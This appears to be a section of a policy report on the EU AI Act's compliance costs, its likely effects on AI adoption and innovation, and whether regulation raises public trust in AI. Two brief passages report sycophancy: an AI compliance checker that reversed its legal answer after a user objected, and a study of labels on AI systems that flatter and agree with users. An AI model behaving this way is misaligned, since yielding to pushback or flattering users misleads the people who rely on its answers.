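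The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) projects savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a package of changes that covers data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. The German AI Association (2026) nevertheless wrote that the projected savings reflected the scale of the problem with the AI Act.

### Reliefs for smaller firms

The most important relief could be simpler quality management. The original Act allowed only microenterprises to use a simplified system, and the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms. The law firm Taylor Wessing says start-ups just above the old threshold would otherwise have faced a heavy burden from their first day. In theory the change applies to 1.57 million companies, but the Commission estimated that only about 7,000 of them develop high-risk AI systems.

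The Commission did not estimate how much a simplified system would save each company, although the system is the largest compliance cost. In the worked example, halving the set-up cost would reduce the start-up's first-year bill from 21% of revenue to about 11%. The Commission did publish a figure for simpler documentation, which would save small mid-caps €2,000 each. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. A saving of €2,000 would be hardly noticeable for most of them.

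Removing duplicate rules could also save companies money. Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU can limit the Act's requirements where certain product-safety laws already protect people at least as well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. Companies that make regulated products may eventually avoid some of the double assessments that Tiplu's head of compliance feared, but until the Commission decides, they have to plan without knowing which ones. The CV-sorting company won't benefit, because no such product law covers its software.

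Raposo calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". This is largely accurate for the high-risk requirements, most of which stay the same. But it understates the relief for quality management if authorities accept a version that a ten-person company can run.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before launching it. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI and to give small firms and start-ups priority access.

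A sandbox could save a start-up money on legal advice, because the company can ask the authority directly how the rules apply to its product. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many start-ups will find joining one worthwhile. The AI sandboxes can't relax the law for participants. Completing one also doesn't create a presumption that the system complies, whereas following a harmonised standard does. A company may also hesitate to show an unfinished product to the authority that could later fine it.

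Evidence from finance is only modestly encouraging. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology after countries introduced sandboxes, but governments may open sandboxes when investors are already becoming interested. Policymakers have reported mixed results for competition, and there is little research on the effects of sandboxes overall.

Sandboxes also take a lot of officials' time and directly help only the companies admitted. Ahern reports that the World Bank found simpler advice centres may help far more small firms, and sooner. A start-up that gets a place in a sandbox still has to write its documentation and build its quality management system. The sandbox mainly reduces the cost of finding out what the law requires, and taxpayers cover part of that cost.

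### Automated compliance checkers

A cheaper way to get advice is an online compliance checker, where a company answers questions about its system to find out which of the Act's rules apply. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, published that September, examined 12 of these tools, including one from the Commission. The study also ran six invented cases, among them a CV-screening program and a spam filter, through the eight tools that work as questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

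The researchers did not calculate how often the tools were right, because the correct legal answer can depend on details that a short case leaves out. They found clear mistakes, though. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban applies to police use in public places. A checker built on ChatGPT wrongly classified a system as banned when the checker ran on the older model GPT-4o, but correctly classified the system as high-risk when it used GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers made sense.

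Misunderstanding the rules can cost a start-up more than getting advice on them. It may abandon a product it wrongly believes is banned, or assume it has no duties and learn otherwise only when a regulator contacts it.

The tools also focus on the cheapest part of compliance, which is determining whether a system is high-risk. Ten of the 12 covered this, but only four or five covered each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as data checks, documentation and human oversight. The gap is understandable, since a questionnaire can't inspect a company's training data, but it leaves most of the compliance work undone.

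The reports were also often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained hedges such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate in legal advice, but the researchers found that the tools often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 contained no instruction for the user. The Commission's checker was among the strongest for features and user support, but 83% of its sentences were hedged.

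The researchers recommend using the tools only for a first orientation. They selected the tools in September 2025, before the Omnibus changed the Act, and developers may have improved them since. For now, a small company will still need to meet with a lawyer, but a checker can help it prepare better questions, which may shorten the meeting.

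## Does regulation reduce the adoption of AI and innovation?

To find out whether compliance costs lead to fewer new products, researchers have to study what firms do, or at least plan to do, when they face a rule. One randomised experiment has tested how AI rules change managers' plans. Most studies of actual behaviour concern the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

This evidence suggests that such rules reduce some adoption and investment, particularly among small and young firms. But the best-known figures probably overstate this effect, and a lack of skills holds back more firms than the law does.

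### An experiment on American managers

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) recruited American managers online in August 2019. They kept 1,245 who worked in healthcare, retail or transport at businesses with at least 50 employees, and randomly assigned them to five groups.

Everyone read the same opening paragraph about how many companies already used AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. The other groups instead read about one of four kinds of regulation:

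- **A general AI law.** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, would make firms disclose how they use AI and report its effects on safety, discrimination and privacy.
- **Rules for the manager's own industry.** Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve medical AI before its sale, and retail managers that the Federal Trade Commission would probably demand assessments. Transport managers read about a road safety agency that preferred voluntary guidance.
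- **Existing law.** Laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already applied to firms that used AI.
- **A privacy law.** California's new act would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

The managers then stated how many business processes they would adopt AI for in the following year, from zero to "10 or more". The average was 3.4.

| What managers read about | Change in planned processes | As a share of the average | Ethical issues that gained importance |
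|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 | −16% | Safety |
| Rules for their industry | −0.39* | −11%* | Safety, transparency |
| Existing law | −0.62 | −18% | Safety, privacy |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | Safety, privacy |

An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance. The other results pass the usual significance test, meaning a difference this large would occur less than one time in 20 if the text had no effect.

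A fall of 0.55 processes is equivalent to roughly every second manager dropping one planned use of AI. Managers who read about the general law also allocated about three percentage points more of their AI budget to strategy, and apparently less to training staff. The total budget did not clearly change. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think" but reduces their adoption of AI.

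The result for existing law makes the other results harder to interpret. These managers' firms already had to obey the laws on negligence and discrimination, yet reading about those laws reduced the managers' plans to adopt AI about as much as reading about a new AI law did. The experiment therefore seems to measure, at least in part, how managers react to a reminder of legal risk rather than to a new rule.

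Small firms reacted most. Those with less than $10 million in revenue cut their plans by about a fifth after reading about the general law. Larger firms cut theirs by about a tenth, though that drop could be due to chance. But the actual bill covered only firms with annual revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. Many of the small firms that cut their plans would therefore have been exempt, but the text they read didn't mention these thresholds.

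Lee and colleagues also conclude that industry-specific rules reduce adoption less than a general law does. Their data hardly support this, because the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the uncertainty in either. In addition, the transport managers read about an agency that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars, which is closer to deregulation than to a new rule.

### Plans to innovate and concern about ethics

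The researchers also measured innovation by asking managers about their plans to cooperate on AI research, file AI patents and introduce new AI products or methods. Across all managers, none of the four texts clearly changed any of these plans.

The effects differed by industry. Healthcare managers who read about the general law became more inclined to file patents. Retail managers became less inclined to file patents or introduce new products. This contrast is plausible because patents are central to drug development and much less important to shops. However, the researchers examined 36 combinations of text, industry and activity. Four passed the usual test for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. The healthcare results are more convincing because they also passed a stricter test.

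Lee and colleagues' estimates do not support their claim that regulation especially reduces innovation in smaller firms. For small firms, the effects on research cooperation, patents and new products were too small to distinguish from zero. Small firms that read about the privacy law even planned to spend a larger share of their AI budget on research.

The results on ethics are more consistent. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety, and some increased concern about privacy or transparency. None clearly increased concern about job losses. The control group had also just read about bias, safety and privacy, so merely mentioning these issues cannot explain the difference, and the legal framing probably does. But rating an issue as important commits a manager to nothing, and one who has just read about a privacy law may rate privacy highly to seem sensible.

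The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), puts the ethics results first and presents lower adoption as the trade-off. Its abstract no longer mentions patents, which were prominent in the draft. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four texts reduced managers' plans to adopt AI and that the shift towards strategy was two to three percentage points. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, by team members Larsen and Lee (2022), repeats the 16% figure.

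The researchers acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the two could differ greatly. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, with no lawyer to tell them whether the law applied to their firm and no competitor to overtake them if they held back. A real law also binds competitors, and firms have years to adjust to it. The experiment is good evidence that legal risk makes managers more cautious at first, but much weaker evidence that a law would leave AI adoption 16% lower.

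### Investment after the GDPR

Most studies of the GDPR use difference-in-differences, which compares how covered and uncovered groups changed after the law took effect. Suppose monthly investment deals fall from 100 to 90 in the EU while they rise from 100 to 105 in the United States. The estimated loss is 15 deals, which is the 10 the EU lost plus the five it would have gained if it had followed the US trend. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law.

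*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) applied this method to venture capital deals between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. Deals fell by about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and by 30.3% for those up to three years old. Ventures selling to consumers lost more deals than those selling to businesses.

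The firms most exposed to the GDPR lost the most, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause. The size of the loss is less certain. If investors moved their money from European to American start-ups, the comparison counts each of those deals twice. For example, if Europe and America each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110, which looks like a loss of 20. The researchers found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so double counting with America cannot explain the whole effect. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect, and the losses were already smaller in the second six months than in the first.

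*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined which investors had pulled back. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. The fall for European investors was 12.98%, which could be due to chance. Joint deals between European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly with the Americans in a supporting role. Some American investors had apparently stopped leading deals but kept investing in Europe, perhaps because a local partner could better judge the legal risk.

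In the current version of that paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) add a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that depend on it less. This removes the influence of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weaker economy. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. This claim is narrower than a general loss of a quarter of all deals, and better supported.

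A drop in the number of deals doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in innovation. Some start-ups that planned to make money by selling personal data without consent may have lost funding because of the GDPR, and legislators would probably count that as a success. The investment studies can't distinguish these companies from ones that would have built something useful.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

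The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing newcomers were not only trivial apps. Developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that stops half of all attempts may also stop nearly half of the successes. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

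A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then made its first large purge of outdated apps. The number of apps in the store fell by 116,654 in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers had to follow the same law, had no comparable drop. Google had also improved its app review and search, which may have discouraged new low-quality apps.

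Apple's store is a useful but imperfect check. Apple charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, whereas Google charged $25 once, so Apple's store probably had fewer neglected apps for a new law to push out. Still, if the GDPR alone had removed a third of Google's apps, Apple's store would probably have shrunk more sharply than it did. Its decline was slow and had begun before the law.

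Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are good evidence that the GDPR caused some exits and prevented some launches. They don't confirm the estimate of a third, because a developer who withdraws one app may keep several others. The survey may also understate the harm, because it missed developers who had left the business.

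The GDPR covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever the developer is based, so the researchers had almost no unaffected apps for comparison. Without Google's records of which apps it removed, nobody can say how many apps are missing because of the GDPR.

### New products and improved ones

*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) compared German firms before and after the GDPR and found a substantial shift from radical innovation, meaning entirely new products, to incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing ones. It used the Mannheim Innovation Panel, a representative survey that has asked German firms about innovation every year since 1993, according to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*. The survey shows what surviving firms do differently, which counts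 of apps and deals reveal little about.

They suggest two ways that compliance affected innovation. Firms had to reorganise their data more thoroughly than they otherwise would have, and this led them to find ways to improve their products. But the same work also used staff and money that could have gone into something new.

In an earlier draft of *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation*, Rammer, Blind and Niebel (2022) reported that the GDPR had increased innovation activity overall but made it more incremental. The shift appeared both in firms that said the law complicated their innovation and in the much smaller group that said it helped. Larger and older firms gained more revenue from the improvements than smaller and younger ones.

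Researchers who counted only the number of innovations could therefore have concluded that the GDPR was good for German firms. Whether it was depends on how much one radical product is worth compared with several improvements, which can't be determined from the survey. The result fits the investment studies, in which the youngest ventures, the ones most likely to be trying something new, lost the most funding.

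### How closely do AI rules resemble the GDPR?

The GDPR is the best available precedent for the EU AI Act because both laws cover the whole EU, bind foreign companies and carry large fines. The GDPR also limited the use of personal data, which many AI companies need. But several differences between the laws suggest that the AI Act should affect fewer products than the GDPR did.

The GDPR applies to nearly every firm that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The GDPR raised costs, and it also reduced revenue by restricting targeted advertising. Among the German app developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties concern how a company tests and documents its product, and don't restrict how it charges for the product.

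The GDPR and the AI Act also treat existing products differently. Apps already in Google's store had to comply with the GDPR from its first day, so some developers withdrew them. High-risk AI systems that are on the market before the AI Act's new duties start can mostly stay there unchanged. The AI Act is therefore less likely to make developers withdraw many products at once, and more likely to discourage new launches.

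Regulation may reduce innovation in Europe because AI companies there have to follow the AI Act on top of the GDPR. A start-up that could afford to comply with either law alone may not be able to afford both.

### When Italy suspended ChatGPT

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 developers, Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

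Their later analysis of more than 36,000 developers gave a more mixed result. Less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The figure of a half covers only two days in one version of the study, so it is not a sound measure of the effect of regulation.

Blocking a tool overnight is also very different from requiring its maker to document it. The episode mainly shows that a sudden ban disrupts people who have built a product into their work and many of them quickly find a way around it.

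### Why firms don't adopt AI

Official statistics show how the law ranks among firms' reasons for not using AI. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives Eurostat's 2025 results for EU firms with at least ten employees that had considered using AI:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.31% |
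| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.72% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 17.79% |

Legal uncertainty ranks second and concerns more than half of these firms, so practitioners' complaints about it have a basis. But the firms in the table are a small minority. BCCI also reports that only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI. That figure presumably excludes firms already using it, since Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of firms used AI in 2025. If so, about 69% of firms neither used AI nor had considered it.

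Legal concerns appear much less common when measured as a share of all businesses. In an analysis of Eurostat data reported by Euronews (2026), 7.51% of European businesses cited unclear legal consequences and 7.95% cited privacy. The same concern can be reported as "more than half" or "one in thirteen" depending on which businesses are counted, so a lobbyist can choose the figure that supports their argument.

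Cost is harder to rank against regulation as a barrier because survey questions about it differ. Non-developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey mentioned cost far more often than regulation. A University of Maryland survey of American executives, covered by Bulldog Reporter, found that firms without AI most often lacked a clear use for it or the expertise to run it. More than 35% of the firms that had adopted AI named high initial costs as a hurdle.

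Firms may also discover obstacles only when they try to use AI. Finland has one of the highest adoption rates in the EU, yet Euronews reports that Finnish businesses complained more than most about missing data and incompatible systems. If few firms in a country mention legal problems, that may be because few have got far enough with AI to encounter them.

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, while the EU was passing the AI Act and starting to apply it. In Germany, it reached 37% in 2026, and 73% among firms with 250 or more employees, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* from Destatis, the national statistics office. EU law has therefore not stopped firms from adopting AI, but adoption might have grown faster without it.

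Differences within the EU are more informative. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in every member state, yet in 2025 the share of firms using AI was 42% in Denmark and about 9% in Greece. Shared laws can't explain most of this gap, although countries may enforce them differently.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed such differences across 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025. They reasoned that strict national rules on digital markets should matter most in industries that depend heavily on digital technology, and found that stricter rules were associated with lower adoption in those industries. Adoption was also lower where rules limited competition among suppliers of services such as energy and communications, and where industries with high staff turnover faced strict rules on hiring and firing.

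In the same study, adoption was lower where more firms reported a mismatch between AI and their skills, data or existing systems, and this link grew stronger over the period. Adoption became less closely linked to costs and to legal, ethical and privacy concerns, possibly because firms became used to the legal questions as more competitors adopted AI, while good engineers remained scarce.

These are correlations, and a country with strict digital rules may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Cette and colleagues used measures of regulation from before 2021, so their results don't test the AI Act. The manager experiment and the GDPR studies don't test it either. No study can measure how complying with the Act's high-risk duties affects investment, product launches or relocation until those duties start.

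Firms may already be reacting in advance. Researchers could test this now by comparing start-ups whose products serve a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications, with start-ups selling similar software for uses the Act does not regulate, before and after the law passed. Polls in which European founders report delays or relocations do not make this comparison.

### Can rules redirect innovation?

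The counter-argument is that regulation changes what firms invent without reducing how much they invent. Its best-known form is the Porter hypothesis, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde's 1995 argument that environmental rules can make firms more innovative and competitive by forcing them to notice waste and opportunities they had overlooked. Larsen and Lee give the example of limits on car emissions, which encouraged manufacturers to develop more efficient, hybrid and electric vehicles.

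The GDPR evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that a rule prompts some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. German firms improved existing products after they reorganised their data. Apps also became less intrusive, although Janßen and colleagues note that this trend had partly begun before the law.

The GDPR studies give little support to the stronger claim that such innovation more than covers the cost of the rule. Entirely new products became less common in Germany, and investors backed fewer young companies. Larger and older firms may have ended up better off, but they would probably have coped well with any new rule.

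The comparison with cars also fits poorly when the buyer gains little from the improvement. A driver who buys an efficient car saves money on fuel, so manufacturers could sell the technology that the rule made them invent. When a company makes its hiring software fairer, most of the benefit goes to job applicants, who do not pay for the software. The employer will pay more only if it values fairness or fears a lawsuit. Innovation in response to AI rules is therefore more likely to pay for itself where the buyer also benefits, as a hospital does from a more accurate program for reading scans.

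The Brookings summary of the manager experiment suggests that a rule could slow adoption by firms that use AI while encouraging firms that make it to invest in neglected areas. For example, if a retailer delays buying a recommendation system until it can explain the results, software companies have a reason to work on explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment covered users in three industries and did not test it.

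### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Critics of European regulation often point out that the largest technology companies are American. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes this less to regulation than to Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and failure to attract enough skilled migrants. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* makes a similar case about AI and reports that roughly three quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 went to American firms.

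The figures on capital support her. Jia, Jin and colleagues report that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU.

A rough calculation suggests that the GDPR could explain only a small part of this gap. If the law had cut all EU venture investment by 26%, the overall estimate for the fall in the number of deals, then investment without the law would have been about 0.27% of GDP, still well under half the American level. This calculation is generous to the critics because it applies the estimate to the whole decade, including the years before the GDPR.

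So the GDPR may well have worsened European start-ups' funding problems, but it did not create them. Bradford's argument also doesn't rule out regulation in general as a cause of Europe's lag. The European market is fragmented partly because each country has its own company, tax and employment law, and bankruptcy rules are regulation too. A founder who blames "regulation" for the lag could be largely right about those laws while being largely wrong about the AI Act.

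## Does regulation make people trust AI more?

Many practitioners believe rules build trust, and the European Commission defends the AI Act partly on the same ground. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) lists consumer trust among the benefits companies get in return for the Act's burdens.

Eguiluz and colleagues use aviation as one of their main precedents. In 1959, the risk of a fatal accident on a flight in North America was about one in 25,000. In the United States and the EU, the risk has since fallen to about one in 29 million. They credit safety rules with much of this improvement and argue that strict oversight also fosters public confidence. But people who have never heard of an aviation regulator can still notice that planes rarely crash, so the example can't separate trust in the rules from trust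 in the safety record.

Regulation can increase the use of AI through trust only if three things happen. People have to know about the rule or see something that results from it, such as a certificate. This awareness has to raise their trust, and the extra trust has to make them use or buy more AI. A weak effect at any step reduces the overall effect. Suppose one in five people learns about a rule, and it persuades one in ten of those people to use a product. The product then gains two new users per 100 people.

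### Wanting rules and trusting AI

Opinion polls are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem, because most of them measure whether people want regulation, and people who want AI regulated may still be wary of it once it is. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a British poll in which 89% of people said it was important to regulate AI. But 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

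People who want AI regulated tend to trust it less. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for measures such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself. Growing support for regulation could therefore be a sign that trust in AI is falling.

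Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*, reports on an Australian survey with a question closer to the claim. Of more than 2,300 people, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. They were predicting their own behaviour, and each person could have imagined different rules. Some may also have said yes mainly because they wanted strong rules.

Comparisons between countries don't show that people trust AI more where it is more regulated. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, compares trust in AI with the share of workers who intentionally use it. In 2025, India and Nigeria ranked highest on both, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were comparatively low on both. The three European countries share a comprehensive AI law, and India and Nigeria have nothing similar, so trust in AI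 can be high without such a law. The comparison doesn't show that the law lowered trust, because most of it did not apply yet and a wary public may be one reason Europe passed it.

### Do people know which rules exist?

Little direct evidence shows how many people know which AI rules protect them. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often wrongly assumed that AI products, including those used in healthcare and recruitment, already had safeguards like the ones the European Commission recommends. A law that creates such a safeguard won't raise the trust of people who thought they already had it.

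Pfeuffer's experiment supports the same conclusion. She showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label that rated the product's trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. People rated products without a label about the same as products with an intermediate one, so they seem to assume middling quality when they have no information. If so, a law that raised every product from poor to middling quality without anyone noticing would not increase trust, even though the products would deserve more of it.

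Much of what the AI Act requires is invisible to the people it protects. A job applicant never sees the technical documentation for the software that sorts her CV. She could look the product up in the EU's database, but probably few applicants will.

The Act's transparency duties are much more visible, but telling people that they are dealing with a machine doesn't seem to reassure them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label among 2,610 people who dealt with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic notice that the system was AI made no detectable difference to how people saw it, and labels that warned of sycophancy slightly lowered trust. These results are a problem for the argument that the Act's most visible duties will make people trust AI more, though they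 don't mean disclosure has failed if its purpose is to help people calibrate their trust.

### What approval is worth to patients

Experiments can test the second step by telling people about a rule and measuring how they respond. The best evidence comes from medicine, where patients already know a regulator. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI would make the first diagnosis of a rash from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits in each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

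The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits, including approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a person would choose a visit, averaged over the others.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
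|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 points |
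| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 points |

An effect of 11.1 points means people chose about 56% of the visits with FDA-approved AI and 44% of those without. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as the choices. So regulatory approval raises trust when people know about it, though less than evidence that the AI works well does.

Patients valued a certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a famous private medical centre that cannot ban products, exactly as much as the regulator's approval. This supports the idea that assurance builds trust, but weakens the case that only a law can provide that assurance. A law may still be necessary to make careless companies seek certification, since they are the least likely to volunteer.

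*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect among 340 American patients, who chose between labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When a label mentioned regulatory approval, people were 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust that device over the alternative, the largest effect of the eight features tested. They were also 13.3 points more likely to prefer to use it.

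The sample came from a registry of people who volunteer for health research, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Approval raised willingness to use the device by only about 6 points among people who had difficulty reading health information, compared with 20 points among more confident readers. The average for all patients could therefore be well below 13 points.

Patients responded more to the approval than to the safety work that a regulator might require. Whether the maker audited the device's safety proactively or reactively made no detectable difference to their choices. In a second experiment, the same people rated labels one at a time. Mentioning approval roughly doubled the odds of a more favourable answer when they were asked whether the label gave them all the information they needed. Relying on approval is efficient if the regulator has examined the device thoroughly, because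 patients can't do so themselves. But if the regulator has done a poor job, patients may stop asking questions too soon.

People in both experiments also knew about the approval, because it was one of a few facts they were shown. A real patient may never learn whether the FDA has approved the AI that reads her scan.

### Certification labels on other products

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested labels outside medicine. Their main example was MyJob, an invented system that decides which job applicants get an interview. Some participants saw a label certifying it as trustworthy AI, with a short explanation, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated their trust in the system and their intention to use such systems on scales from 1 to 7.

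In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised the intention to use AI by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The researchers recruited these people through social media and direct messages, and most lived in Germany. In the third experiment, they used quotas to match the 846 participants to the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised the intention by only about 0.6 points in that experiment, which is probably the best of the four estimates for the general public.

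The third experiment also tested how a label affects products that don't have one. After rating the first system, everyone rated a second system and read that it had no certificate.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system had a label | First system had no label |
|---|---|---|
| First system: trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| First system: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system, never labelled: trust in its competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
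| Second system, never labelled: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Intended use rose by 0.64 points for the labelled system and fell by 0.29 for the unlabelled one. If a certified product had three uncertified rivals and each lost 0.29 points, their total loss of 0.87 would exceed its gain. This example is hypothetical, because the experiment did not test several rivals, but it shows that a label can help one company without increasing the use of AI overall. A compulsory rule avoids part of this problem because every legal product of the same kind has to meet it. The only unlabelled products would then be those the law considers low-risk, such as spam filters, and people might trust them less for no good reason.

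MyJob does not exist, so participants could judge its quality only from the description and the label. The label still increased their trust, so labels can raise trust whether or not the product deserves it. Pfeuffer's graded labels are more useful in this respect than a pass-or-fail certificate, which can't warn people that a product only just passed. A low rating reduced trust, people's intention to use the product and the value they placed on it.

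### When labels do nothing

Other experiments found weaker effects or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. They also wanted verification more than any other kind of seal, although they understood it least.

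The results may differ because it matters who issues the seal. Americans have known the FDA and the Mayo Clinic for decades, but they have little basis for judging a seal from an unfamiliar institute. Trust in AI regulators is mixed. Across 25 countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2025), a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, and 34% did not. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted it, but only about four in ten in Greece and Italy. An EU certificate could therefore reassure more buyers in Germany than in Greece.

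Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust in it to do so. In a survey of 2,036 Americans covered by Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), people trusted independent experts and non-profits more than politicians or technology companies to set limits on AI. A law that relies on independent assessors might therefore gain more trust than one enforced by a ministry, though poll answers about institutions may not predict how people would respond to an actual certificate.

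What people worry about matters too. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people chosen to match the Swiss census. Labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. They could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well a system performs were harder to address. (de Almeida and colleagues found no such difference between high and low stakes when they compared recruitment with music recommendations.)

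A label may also add little to a product that people already trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes earlier research on a "trust tipping point", in which labels raised trust only below a certain level of trustworthiness. If this holds for AI, certification should help unknown start-ups more than famous companies, which would partly offset the heavier compliance burden on small firms.

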